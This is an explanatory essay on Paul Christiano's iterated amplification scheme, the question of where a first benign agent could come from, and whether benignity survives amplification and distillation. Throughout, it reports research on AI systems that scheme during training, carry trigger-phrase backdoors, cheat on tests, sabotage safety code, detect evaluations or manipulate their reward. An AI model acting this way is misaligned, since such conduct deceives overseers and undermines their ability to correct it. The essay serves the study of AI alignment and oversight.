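# Where's the first benign agent? An objection to bootstrapping iterated amplification

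## How the bootstrapping scheme works and what "benign" means

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed building powerful, trustworthy AI in rounds, with each trusted agent helping to train a slightly stronger one. A 2017 post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, "Where's the first benign agent?", asks where the first trusted agent would come from and whether its successors would still be trustworthy after many rounds.

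Christiano's scheme responds to a trade-off in machine learning. A developer can reward a system whenever the outcome looks good. The system may then find strategies no human would have thought of, but the reward is only a stand-in for what the developer cares about, and hard optimization of a slightly wrong stand-in can end in disaster. The developer can instead train the system to copy an expert, or to take small steps an expert would approve of. This is safer but limits the system to roughly the expert's level. Christiano wants to use only this safer kind of training and still produce a system far more capable than the expert.

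Christiano published a first explicit version of the scheme, called ALBA, in 2016. In *alba*, its public code, he presents ALBA as a candidate way to train an aligned reinforcement learner, meaning a system that learns from rewards and pursues what its users want. He wrote the code, which runs on mocked-up AI capabilities, to pin down how the proposal would work. He warned that the system was theoretical and still had "deal-breaking problems".

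### One round of ALBA

The overseer supplies the judgements that train the next agent. In the first round, the overseer is a human, H. In later rounds, it is a machine or a person working with machines.

H oversees a learning algorithm whose capability the designers can limit with a parameter, c. They set c low enough that the trained agent is no more capable than H. A more capable agent might find actions that look good to H but aren't, and H's ratings would stop being a useful guide.

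H then rates the learner's actions, and training pushes the learner towards whatever would get the best immediate rating. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the sum of its future rewards, so planning helps it, including in ways its trainers never foresaw. An ALBA agent is trained to maximize only its next rating, so any foresight in its actions comes from the overseer looking ahead when rating them. An overseer who cannot tell a good chess move from a bad one will not produce a strong chess player this way.

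The result is an agent, A₀, that can do roughly what H can do and the algorithm can also learn. It is therefore no better than H at anything, but it is much faster and cheaper, and it can run in thousands of copies. *Distillation* means turning a slow, trusted overseer into a fast agent like this, whether the agent learns to reproduce the overseer's output or to earn its approval.

With distillation alone, each agent is at best as capable as its overseer, so a chain of agents that each train the next would get weaker. The scheme therefore also needs *amplification*, which builds a slower but more capable system by letting an overseer make many calls to an existing agent. In Christiano's example, H has an hour to think about a question and can consult A₀ thousands of times during that hour. H's final answer is the output of the combined system.

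Suppose the job is to be a personal assistant. H can have one copy of A₀ find a time for a recurring meeting, another balance the client's budget and another order lunch, and then combine their answers. H could have done each of these tasks, given the time, but H and the copies together should make better decisions than H alone, just as a chief executive with a staff gets more done than one without. This system costs thousands of times as much to run as A₀, so it is too expensive to use as a product, but it is good enough to train the next agent.

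So the combined system takes over as overseer. The designers raise c a little and train a new agent, A₁, on the system's judgements. If all goes well, A₁ is more capable than A₀ and runs about as fast. H then works with copies of A₁, that larger system trains A₂, and so on. "Bootstrapping" refers to this repetition.

The rounds could add up quickly. In the simplest case, each new agent perfectly imitates one human who has two copies of the previous agent to help, and the starting agent is a rock, which contributes nothing. The first new agent therefore does the work of one human. The second imitates a human with two human-level helpers, so it does the work of three, and the next two agents do the work of seven and fifteen. After n rounds the agent does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, which is 1,023 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. Real distillation would lose something each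 time, so these figures illustrate the scheme's ambition rather than forecast its results.

Christiano also sketches an argument that the climb would not stall. Suppose the fast agents levelled off at some capability s, below what the learning algorithm could reach. He assumes that for any level short of the maximum, there is some agent below it whose amplified version is above it, and that a more capable agent always gives a more capable amplified system. As the fast agents approach s, one of them must then become more capable than the agent whose amplified version exceeds s. Its own amplified version, the next overseer, therefore also exceeds s. Distillation keeps the gain because the algorithm still has room to learn, which contradicts the supposition that the agents levelled off at s. Both assumptions are substantial. The first implies that at least some people, given enough time and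 enough assistants, could solve any problem that a much greater intelligence could solve. Christiano himself regards "capability", as the argument uses it, as a leaky abstraction.

He also wants the method to be cheap, since developers may well skip a safe method that costs far more than an unsafe one. If learning from an overseer adds 10% to the ordinary cost of training, and the trainers consult the overseer once every 10,000 runs of the agent at the cost of 1,000 runs per consultation, the total overhead is 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%, which he said he would be happy with. Training a long series of separate agents could add much more than this, unless the early ones are much cheaper. If each takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier agents together add only about 25% to the cost of the last.

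### From ALBA to iterated amplification

The proposal soon acquired other names. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, published a critique of it on its blog and gave "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" as descriptions of the same approach (MIRI, 2018). Ajeya Cotra used the longer name, often shortened to IDA or "iterated amplification", as the title of an exposition.

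When ALBA was renamed iterated amplification, the loop stayed the same but some details changed. ALBA is a particular algorithm, while iterated amplification is closer to a template that needs a method of amplifying and a method of distilling. Nobody had fully specified either method when the new name was introduced. ALBA leaves open whether the human takes part in the later rounds, since copies of the agent could divide up a problem among themselves. In the usual account of iterated amplification, the human directs the current agent's copies in every round. This account is also more definite about where the first agent comes from. The agent learns by imitating H, through an assumed form of imitation learning much stronger than any that existed at the time.

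The newer account compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that quickly suggests moves. A slower search amplifies the network by consulting it many times to find a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then distils the search by teaching the network to predict the move the search will choose. The comparison has an important limit, because a personal assistant's work has no equivalent of the rules that decide who won a game of Go. A bad round of training in Go shows up as lost games, but the scheme must rely on the overseer's judgement being sound.

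Christiano has also considered replacing the series of agents with a single agent that learns continuously while helping to define its own reward. He thought this design was more practical, and it would look more like ordinary machine learning. But the agent could manipulate its reward, and the manipulated reward would then favour more manipulation. To break this loop, H would sometimes have to judge without the agent's help or consult an older copy of it. Either fix brings back some of the separate rounds, and the safety argument is easier to state when the rounds are separate.

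### The safety argument as an induction

The argument is structured like a proof by induction, which shows that something holds for every whole number by proving it for the first and then proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Aₙ is the fast agent after round n, and Amp(Aₙ) is the slow system that H builds out of many calls to Aₙ.

- A₀ is benign.
- If Aₙ is benign, then Amp(Aₙ) is benign.
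- If Amp(Aₙ) is benign, then the agent trained on its judgements, Aₙ₊₁, is benign.

If all three lines hold, every agent in the series is benign, however capable it becomes. The argument is attractive because nobody has to check a superhuman agent directly, which a human may be unable to do.

Christiano usually starts one step earlier, with a benign human, and gets A₀ by distilling that human. The first line then depends on training, and holds only if the human is benign and the training preserves that. Either way, the induction needs a first case. The argument also depends on the other two lines, and if each round is only very likely to preserve benignity, the risk may build up over many rounds.

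The third line requires the agent to behave well both in training and outside it, where it will meet inputs unlike any it has trained on. It may handle these clumsily, but it must not start working against its users. Christiano calls this robustness, and in 2017 he considered it the largest technical uncertainty in the plan. He had not formalized the amplification or distillation step, and was unsure that anyone could do so completely. The argument also covers only components that a system learns end to end. An AI that combines learned parts with explicit planning would need a separate argument for the planning.

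### What "benign" means

The induction is meant to pass on one property, being benign, so a lot depends on what "benign" means. Christiano gave his clearest account in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has pressed him on the scheme for years. He explained that *malign* means actively optimizing for something bad, and that a *benign* agent is one that isn't doing that. The definition is about what the agent is aiming at, so calling an agent benign implies very little about the results it will produce.

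Wei Dai had asked about an AI that leads its user to false philosophical conclusions, perhaps about the user's own values, either through its own actions or by passing on messages that another AI had designed to mislead. He argued that surely nobody could call such a system benign.

Christiano disagreed outright about the misleading messages. He replied that a window is benign even though it won't protect you from seeing something through it that drives you crazy. The window is benign in the sense that it has no intent to harm. Whether its owner is safe from what is on the other side is a separate question about how well the owner does in a conflict, and for that Christiano's hope rests on an AI that is powerful as well as benign. He was more cautious about the AI's own influence. If the agent is trying to help its user think in the way the user wants to think, he would call it benign even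 if the thinking goes wrong. Such an agent would also try to let the user settle hard questions later, if the user would rather wait.

A benign agent therefore need not be competent, and Christiano accepts that a benign AI could blow up the world by mistake. Benignity is still useful because a benign assistant does not deliberately hide its mistakes or time them to do the most damage, so its users have a fair chance of catching them. A malign agent becomes more dangerous as its skill increases.

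A benign agent also doesn't need to share human values, or even know what they are. Christiano pointed out that he doesn't know what another person really wants, even in everyday matters, but can still do his best to help them get it. He thought the same would be true of an alien whose mind worked nothing like his. The first agent, A₀, therefore has to meet a much less demanding requirement than it might seem. It only has to be trying to help, so nobody has to write down what humanity values and load it into A₀.

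Christiano had earlier spoken of agents as "aligned at capacity c", where c is again a level of capability. A critic objected that the phrase makes no sense because alignment cannot be separated from capacity. For example, a weak agent might maximize a reward that matches human happiness perfectly, but only in ordinary circumstances. This agent looks aligned. If it became powerful enough to push the world into extraordinary circumstances, it would do terrible things in pursuit of the same goal.

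Christiano answered that he instead meant an agent that tries to do what we want on *every* input, and does so with competence c. He thought the objection fails under this definition. If an agent chooses a goal for its successor, and humans can plainly see that pursuing the goal would make them lose control of the situation, then the agent was not doing its best for them. A benign agent might still choose badly through ignorance, which he treated as a problem to examine case by case. He also remarked in passing that "benign" was more likely to prove a useful concept than "aligned at capacity c". He did not explain why, but one possible reason is that capability is supposed to rise in every round of the induction while the safety property stays fixed, and a property is easier to reason about if it is not tied to a capability level.

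He also said that "benign" was still extremely informal, and his own descriptions of it do not quite agree. In *Corrigibility*, a post from June 2017, he wrote that a benign agent "optimizes in accordance with our preferences", which is a stronger condition than having no bad aim. A window has no bad aim, but it hardly seems to optimize in accordance with our preferences. An agent bent on computing digits of pi is harder to classify, because its aim is harmless in itself but could still lead it to take resources that people need.

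A deeper difficulty is saying what a trained system is optimizing for. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that the system optimizes for whatever its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, but humans want many other things. Without a better way to identify what a system is optimizing for, nobody yet knows how to apply "not optimizing for something bad" to a neural network.

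By the time he wrote *Corrigibility*, he was himself calling benignity a "slippery concept". He still thought it coherent to treat benignity as the property that each round preserves, but wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility instead. He used the term to mean a broad disposition to keep overseers informed and help them correct the system's mistakes.

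## The objection: where a first benign agent could come from

"Where's the first benign agent?" was posted on 15 April 2017 by the account IAFF-User-214, as a link to an outside blog. The argument below is a reconstruction based on the title, not a summary of the post.

Iterated amplification needs a first agent that is both benign and useful. A rock is benign because it isn't optimizing for anything, and Christiano's simplest version of the scheme starts from one. But a rock can't help, so the human does all the work of the first round. The obvious candidates for an agent that is both benign and useful are the human overseer, a system that imitates the human, and a weak system trained on the human's approval.

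### The human overseer

Christiano usually takes a person as the first benign agent, but nobody knows whether any human is benign in the sense the induction requires. In his work on making agents more reliable, a policy (a rule that fixes what an agent does with each possible input) counts as benign only if it is benign for *all* inputs. Most people who agree to help with a budget or a meeting schedule are not plotting against whoever asked, but that doesn't show they would be benign on every input.

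People take bribes, give in to threats and fall for clever arguments. Stuart Armstrong, the critic of "aligned at capacity c", called humans "very hackable". In ordinary life this is a limited problem, because nobody can try a million messages on the same person and keep the one that works. A system that reproduces H's responses is more vulnerable because it runs in thousands of copies and sees far more inputs than H ever would, some of which could come from other AIs searching for H's weak points.

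Christiano's definition of "benign" makes this problem a little less serious, because someone who does harm after being deceived by a message is still trying to help and so is still benign. But a person is no longer benign if a message wins them over to a bad cause. In practice the two cases will often be hard to tell apart, especially when the message is about what the person should value.

One repair is to give H only short inputs and a short time to work. This makes H a safer starting point than an unrestricted human, because an attacker has less room to manipulate H and H has less time to drift into a strange state of mind. But the restriction also rules out most hard problems. For example, a person who sees one paragraph at a time cannot judge a long proof unless helpers can split it into pieces that each make sense alone.

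Christiano treats human judgement as an unsolved part of the plan. In his reply to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, he agreed that people will need to understand deliberation better before they can be confident in any alignment scheme. He wanted to identify exactly which facts about deliberation the scheme depends on, whereas most MIRI researchers wanted a broader account of good reasoning.

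Even if H counts as benign, H is slow and expensive, and there is only one H. So the first benign *AI* has to come from training.

### A learner that imitates the human

An imitation learner is a system trained to output what a reference human would have done. If it does this perfectly, it is benign wherever the human is, and the base case of the induction holds. The worry is that good predictions during training don't show what process produces them.

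Training searches for an internal procedure that predicts H well. One such procedure models H and outputs the result. Another has a goal of its own, works out that it is in training, and predicts H accurately because training would otherwise alter or replace it. The two give the same outputs on the training data, but differ later on some input where the second can better achieve its goal by doing something H would not.

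Christiano himself gave an early, rather extreme version of this argument in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). He imagines an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that could have generated its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs simulate entire universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes, realize that someone is relying on such a predictor, and arrange their universe's output to influence the predictions. No one can build this predictor, but the example shows that a system whose only task is prediction can still contain agents with other plans.

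The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen has defended imitation against this sort of argument. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), he, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitator that guards against treacherous models of the human. It keeps a weighted collection of candidate models and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of the most plausible models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human what to do.

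Suppose the imitator uses two models of the human. An honest model gives a 70% chance that the human would send a report and a 30% chance that the human would ask for more data. A treacherous model gives 20% to sending the report, 30% to asking for data and 50% to leaking a password. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it sends the report with probability 0.2, asks for data with probability 0.3 and never leaks the password. The other half of the time, it consults the human. If the human then sends the report, the honest model's weight relative to the treacherous one rises by a factor of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so the treacherous model loses influence because it put probability on the leak.

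As long as an accurate model of the human is among the plausible ones, the imitator can't take any action more often than the human would. The paper proves that if an event would be unlikely with the human in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is bounded. It also proves that requests for help become rare over time.

This answers the argument from hidden goals, but only under certain conditions. If treacherous models start out with vastly more weight than the accurate one, the imitator must either keep comparing a huge number of models, and so query the human constantly, or risk dropping the accurate one. The human also has to be available to answer. Engineers do not build imitators this way, however. Training a neural network produces one network, with no list of rival models to compare.

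Cohen and Hutter later made a broader case in *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They argue that an accurate imitator of people does what people would do, and that people very rarely try to exterminate humanity. They also rebut six opposing arguments. Most of these describe how some subroutine inside the imitator could take control of the imitator's behaviour for its own ends, and Cohen and Hutter find each one implausible.

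This argument has some force, because a scheming predictor has to do everything a plain predictor does and also keep track of when to defect, which should count against it if training favours economical solutions. The usual reply is that almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to predict well during training, so there may be many more scheming solutions than plain ones. Neither argument settles how often ordinary training would find a schemer. The induction also requires more than avoiding extinction, since an imitator could leave humanity alive and still mislead the overseer who relies on it to train the next agent.

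### A weak learner trained on approval

ALBA's first agent, A₀, is a weak learner of this kind. Christiano defended such a starting point in his exchange with Armstrong. He wrote that a supervised learner, a system trained on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, is "basically trying to do what I want", though it is usually very weak. On inputs like the ones it trained on, he said, it will not kill him "except by incompetence". In the same comment he conceded that such a learner may generalize catastrophically to new situations, and he called this a key problem. Armstrong replied that this probably summed up his whole objection.

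Christiano answered that the problem is not specific to his scheme. An agent trained on a flawless reward could also behave terribly in unfamiliar situations, and if an AI could robustly maximize any reward it was given, his scheme would not suffer from bad generalization either. He therefore wanted to treat the problem separately, as part of the general work of making machine learning reliable, and to use ALBA to address where the reward comes from. He allowed that reliability might turn out to be the main difficulty in aligning such systems, and thought this was the more common view among machine learning researchers. He said that if every learned system fails catastrophically in some situation, the remedy is to rely less on learning.

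That is a fair point about how to divide up the research, but knowing that rival schemes also lack a first agent does not help us find one.

A₀'s weakness provides some protection. A system that can't plan is also unable to plot, and one barely more capable than a rock is benign almost automatically. But H needs assistants that can balance a budget and eventually ones that can help judge the work of a more capable agent. A₀ has to be strong enough to help with that, and weak enough or well enough trained not to be dangerous.

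### How capable the first agent must be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thinks there is no such agent. He explained why in 2018, in a long comment on an FAQ about Christiano's research agenda. He was partly guessing at the plan, and said he expected Christiano to reply that it was different.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky accepts that gradient descent is neutral in the sense that it has no aims, but he doesn't think it can align a highly capable system. He argues that if the plan is for an aligned agent to produce aligned successors better than gradient descent could, the first such agent must already be very intelligent. As a comparison, a person of IQ 100 could not, in his view, build an aligned human of IQ 140 even in a thousand years. So the plan requires a smart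 and dangerous agent at the first step, when gradient descent is the only tool available for aligning it.

He also distinguished neutrality from accuracy. In his view, a developer who trains for some behaviour X gets a system that mostly does X but has "weird squiggles" elsewhere. His evidence was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that they look ordinary to a person but cause a network to misread them. He thought these flaws would remain even with as much computing power as anyone will have. When an agent with such flaws takes over training, it is no longer a neutral tool, because its flaws affect what its successor learns.

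Corrigibility itself may be hard to train. Yudkowsky thinks it probably has a simpler core than human values as a whole, but that deference is unnatural for a mind. He compares it to a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and keeps believing it however much it learns, with no other defect in its reasoning. He expects such a mind is possible, but doesn't expect anyone to produce it by training a system on examples of what people think would follow if 51 were prime, because almost everything else the system learned would push against the belief. He thinks a trained habit of deferring to humans would come under similar pressure as the agent grew more intelligent.

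Christiano replied that the scheme does not have to work on the first try. Developers can experiment on small systems, where failure is not catastrophic, and fix the method before anything depends on it. He compared this to a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work to get running and more work the first few times it is scaled up. After that, its users can respond to faster computers by increasing the security settings. He put the chance that alignment is a task of this kind at more than one in three, and read Yudkowsky as more than 90% confident that it is not. He added that he took the other possibility seriously, and that even if he completely agreed with Yudkowsky on this point, he would still be far from MIRI's public position.

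Part of Yudkowsky's argument seems not to apply to the scheme as Christiano describes it. Gradient descent still does the training in every round, and A₀ helps H to judge. To be useful, A₀ only has to make H a somewhat better judge, which is a much smaller job than designing a mind. The argument about squiggles is harder to answer, because A₀ is also a product of gradient descent and will have whatever flaws gradient descent leaves. In 2018, people had to rely mostly on intuition to judge how serious those flaws would be in an agent of modest ability, but developers now have such agents to examine.

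### Fine-tuned language models

Modern language models are trained through both imitation and approval. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of mostly human-written text, which teaches it to imitate people in general rather than one trusted person. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings to make it a helpful assistant.

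In 2025 the AI company Anthropic outlined almost this recipe for an early system with expert-level skills in some important fields. Developers would start with a pretrained model and try to fine-tune it into a helpful, harmless and honest agent. They would then look for signs of failure by auditing the model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring the model after release. Anthropic predicted that a scaled-up version of these checks could, without further breakthroughs, almost entirely remove the risk of unwittingly putting a misaligned agent of about human-expert level where it could do severe harm.

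Some researchers think the base case is already settled. They point out that current models are mostly kind and rather naive, that it is hard to make them dishonest by prompting alone, and that more training has tended to make them better at doing what their developers intend. One has argued that the induction's first step holds because Claude Opus 3, a model from 2024, exists. Others drew the opposite lesson from the same period, citing coding models that cheat on their tests and models that can tell when someone is evaluating them. They expect both problems to get worse as developers reward models for results on long tasks.

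The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen once held a view close to the optimists'. He taught newcomers that a language model is only a simulator, which imitates many characters without being any of them, and that after a little fine-tuning it would still be close enough to a simulator to be safe. He withdrew the claim in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, saying that he had absorbed fashionable ideas and tried too hard to draw lessons from the best technology of the time.

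An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, is directly relevant to how much a little fine-tuning can do. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

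In the control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code with the requests rewritten so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore did not cause the misalignment, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant who wrote them.

In another variant, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger phrase. The trained model behaved well on ordinary questions and badly when the phrase appeared. This is the most worrying version for the induction, since an overseer who didn't know the phrase could test the agent at length and still pass it as benign.

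There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers deliberately chose harmful data, which no one would use to train a base agent. Most of the model's answers were still acceptable. And a chatbot that says it wants to enslave humanity may be playing a villain rather than optimizing for anything, so it may not be malign in Christiano's sense.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a setup closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety project meant to detect such cheating,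 it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chats made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading beyond cheating.

This kind of sabotage matters more to Christiano's scheme than an alarming answer in a chat does, because A₀ is meant to help H train and check A₁.

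Tests can sometimes catch a bad candidate before developers rely on it, but a candidate that passes may still not be benign, particularly if it can tell when it is being tested.

It is also unclear what a developer should do after a failure. One commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* expected the first AI capable of months of high-level research to scheme against its developers, and thought it much easier to train away the signs of scheming than the scheming itself. On this view, developers who find a scheming candidate have to stop, since more training would mostly make it better at hiding its scheming.

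The standard for passing depends on the job. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing safety work over to AIs entirely, which requires more of an agent than helping H with small tasks. Such AIs would need sound judgement where feedback is poor or absent, and would need to stay aligned on messy, philosophical work that is hard to check. The post still concludes that if developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time, full deference to AIs only slightly above the minimum necessary ability is probably the best option available, though at huge risk. A developer can find out fairly easily whether an agent balances a budget honestly, but the people grading the harder work may not know what a good answer looks like.

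## Whether benignity survives each round

Suppose developers do find a benign first agent. Amplification and distillation must then both preserve its benignity in every round.

### Armstrong's chain of rewards

In his objection to "aligned at capacity c", Stuart Armstrong described how the scheme could fail without any single round going visibly wrong. A human works out a reward, r₁, for a limited agent, A₁. With more time and speed, A₁ becomes a stronger system that works out r₂ for A₂, and so on. At best, he thinks, these rewards converge on a reward r that matches human happiness only in the circumstances people thought to test.

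Suppose r depends on how happy people report being. This works while the agents can only run errands and plan budgets. Eventually one agent is strong enough to take over, and it can push r higher by drugging the people who make the reports. Its overseer won't stop it, because the overseer maximizes r too. The agents' goal was wrong from the first round and didn't change in later ones.

Christiano replied that maximizing r is not the same as trying to do what people want. By that standard, Armstrong's agents were never benign, so his chain is not a counterexample. But Christiano conceded that a benign agent might still pass r on to its successor by mistake, for instance because it didn't know how to tell the successor to leave humans in meaningful control.

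Another participant in the exchange pointed out that an ALBA agent gets its foresight from its overseer, so if the overseer is bad at taking over the world, the agent should be too. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if training produces an agent that cares only about its next rating.

### Whether a whole inherits the virtues of its parts

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) attacks both amplification and distillation, and includes Christiano's replies alongside the criticisms.

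On amplification, Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. The whole can therefore understand something that the part does not, and Yudkowsky argues that a system can also fail to be good even though its parts are. If good people operate a giant computer by hand and none of them knows what program it is running, their goodness has no effect on the program.

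Yudkowsky thought the amplified system might be such a machine. Christiano had described to him a system of people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and tested the idea on Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires understanding calculus. He imagined agents who each start the day knowing arithmetic and can get no further than algebra by evening. He could not see how they would ever invent the method unless they were blindly running a program that understood calculus when they didn't. In that case, the program's aims would determine what happened.

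Christiano replied that he was not claiming that every system of aligned parts is aligned. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimization, and he proposed starting with weak agents that don't perform them, combining the agents without introducing any, and repeating. He agreed that benign agents can still carry out harmful optimization together, for example by searching for whatever output wins their approval, and that "then we're back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can break intellectual work into pieces, and he wanted to settle that question with experiments on simple tasks.

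This reply adds a condition to the induction: besides Aₙ being benign, H must avoid combining copies of it in a harmful way, which may be hard to recognize. In one of Christiano's examples, the group first asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour is best by those values. Both questions sound innocent, but together they can produce a system that pursues a fixed guess about the user's values and has no reason to accept correction. Christiano did not expect H to avoid such problems by being sensible, and thought researchers would first need a better theory of which kinds of optimization cause them.

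### How exact the imitation must be

Yudkowsky's objection to distillation starts from what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test whether the program does only that, and doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. A program trained on the first test may therefore have side effects that the test doesn't detect.

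Yudkowsky was excited by Christiano's work because exact imitation would avoid this problem. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person has only that person's properties, but whether an imperfect copy can be trusted depends on how it differs from the person. He would accept a copy that behaved just like Christiano but had an IQ five points lower. A copy that merely fooled human judges would offer no protection against anything the judges couldn't detect.

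He also argued that exact imitation is harder than outperforming the original. A Go program that scholars can't tell from the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is harder to build than one that beats him. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could imitate people closely enough might therefore have to be superintelligent already, and the developers would need some other way to trust it.

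Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped instead for informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer can see enough of an agent's reasoning to tell when an action has a bad hidden purpose. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly, or for proving that it won't. The imitations could then make plenty of mistakes, as long as being less intelligent didn't make them malign. He wrote that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if someone convinced him that either tool was impossible.

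The smarter overseer comes from the previous rounds of the scheme. Each round relies only on earlier ones, so this isn't circular, but one undetected failure would also corrupt the overseer that is supposed to catch the next failure.

### Reliability amplification

Even an agent that is nearly always benign can cause trouble when H calls it many times. Christiano imagines a copy of himself that, on one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn.

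Suppose an agent goes wrong on 0.1% of calls, and each amplified answer depends on 100 calls all going right. The amplified system then fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If distillation preserves this rate, the next agent fails on almost one call in ten, and an amplified system that needs 100 correct calls from it nearly always fails.

*Reliability amplification* means combining several mostly reliable agents into a more reliable one. The simplest method is to send each call to three independent copies and take the majority answer. If each copy errs with probability ε, the probability that at least two err is 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or about 3ε² when ε is small. For the agent above, this cuts the error per call from 0.1% to about 0.0003%. Over 100 calls the failure rate is about 0.03%, which is lower than the rate at the start of the round.

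| Starting error and method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, no voting | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1%, majority of three | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1%, majority of three | 2.9% | 22% |

The last row shows that voting does not always lower the failure rate. With 100 calls, the failure rate after voting is about 300ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below about 1/300. An agent that starts below this threshold gets more reliable every round, and one that starts above it gets less reliable. Using more calls per answer lowers the threshold, to about 1/3,000 for 1,000 calls.

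All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. If they always fail together, voting doesn't help. Even if only one error in ten hits all three copies at once, those errors alone bring the failure rate over 100 calls to about 1%, ten times the starting rate. Copies of one trained network share all their flaws, so independence is a strong assumption.

Christiano's version is more elaborate, because most useful questions have many good answers. Three agents talk, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals they approve of. They must be able to recognize good proposals other than their own. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with good answers can't agree with each other, no voting rule can push the error below 1%. Plans that unfold over time are even harder, because once the group takes the first step of one agent's plan, the others must understand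 it well enough to continue if that agent goes bad. The agents also need to be about equally capable, since a malicious superintelligence could talk two ordinary humans into almost anything.

The discussion also takes time, so reliability amplification makes the agents somewhat less capable. Ordinary amplification makes them less reliable, so Christiano needs some mixture of the two that improves both capability and reliability. He thought this was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

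Training on ratings offers some protection that imitation doesn't. If the overseer gives a perverse rating 1% of the time, the average rating changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to make a terrible action look attractive.

### Security amplification

Christiano calls an input that fools every copy an attack. Voting doesn't help against attacks. If a clever argument persuades H to sabotage the project, it will persuade ten copies of H too.

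*Security amplification* means combining copies of an agent into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy. In Christiano's proposal, the group splits a question into simpler ones, and splits those again, until they are too simple to split. If even the simplest attack on a person is more complex than these basic questions, no copy sees an input that could contain an attack. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one person, and Christiano hoped to repeat the process until no feasible attack was left.

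He defined the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person would come up with Q at random. He was sure this was not the right definition, but it suggests a test. Ten people who each generate a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about two million a year, and he guessed that deliberately hunting for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as generating questions at random. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

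Splitting questions also destroys some abilities. People who translate well usually can't explain how they do it, and they can't use the skill if nobody sees a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and only be able to suggest that the user consult a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept this if the remaining simple abilities can still be combined into arbitrarily intelligent reasoning, which is an open question.

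One critic argued that any such system good enough to answer general questions could probably also run whatever program an attacker hid in the input. Each copy would see a harmless step while the copies together ran the program. This resembles Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. Hiding the full input from each copy would make the attack harder for any of them to notice.

### Experiments on distillation

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues tested what distillation passes on in language models. They reported that a teacher model can give a student its traits through data that seem unrelated to them. In the standard design, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune the student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes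 says cats. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The induction could fail if a teacher is not quite benign. H could check every answer the teacher gives, find nothing wrong, and still train the teacher's flaw into the next agent. But in the experiments, the student picks up traits that the teacher already has, so the results give no reason to expect a fully benign teacher to produce a malign student.

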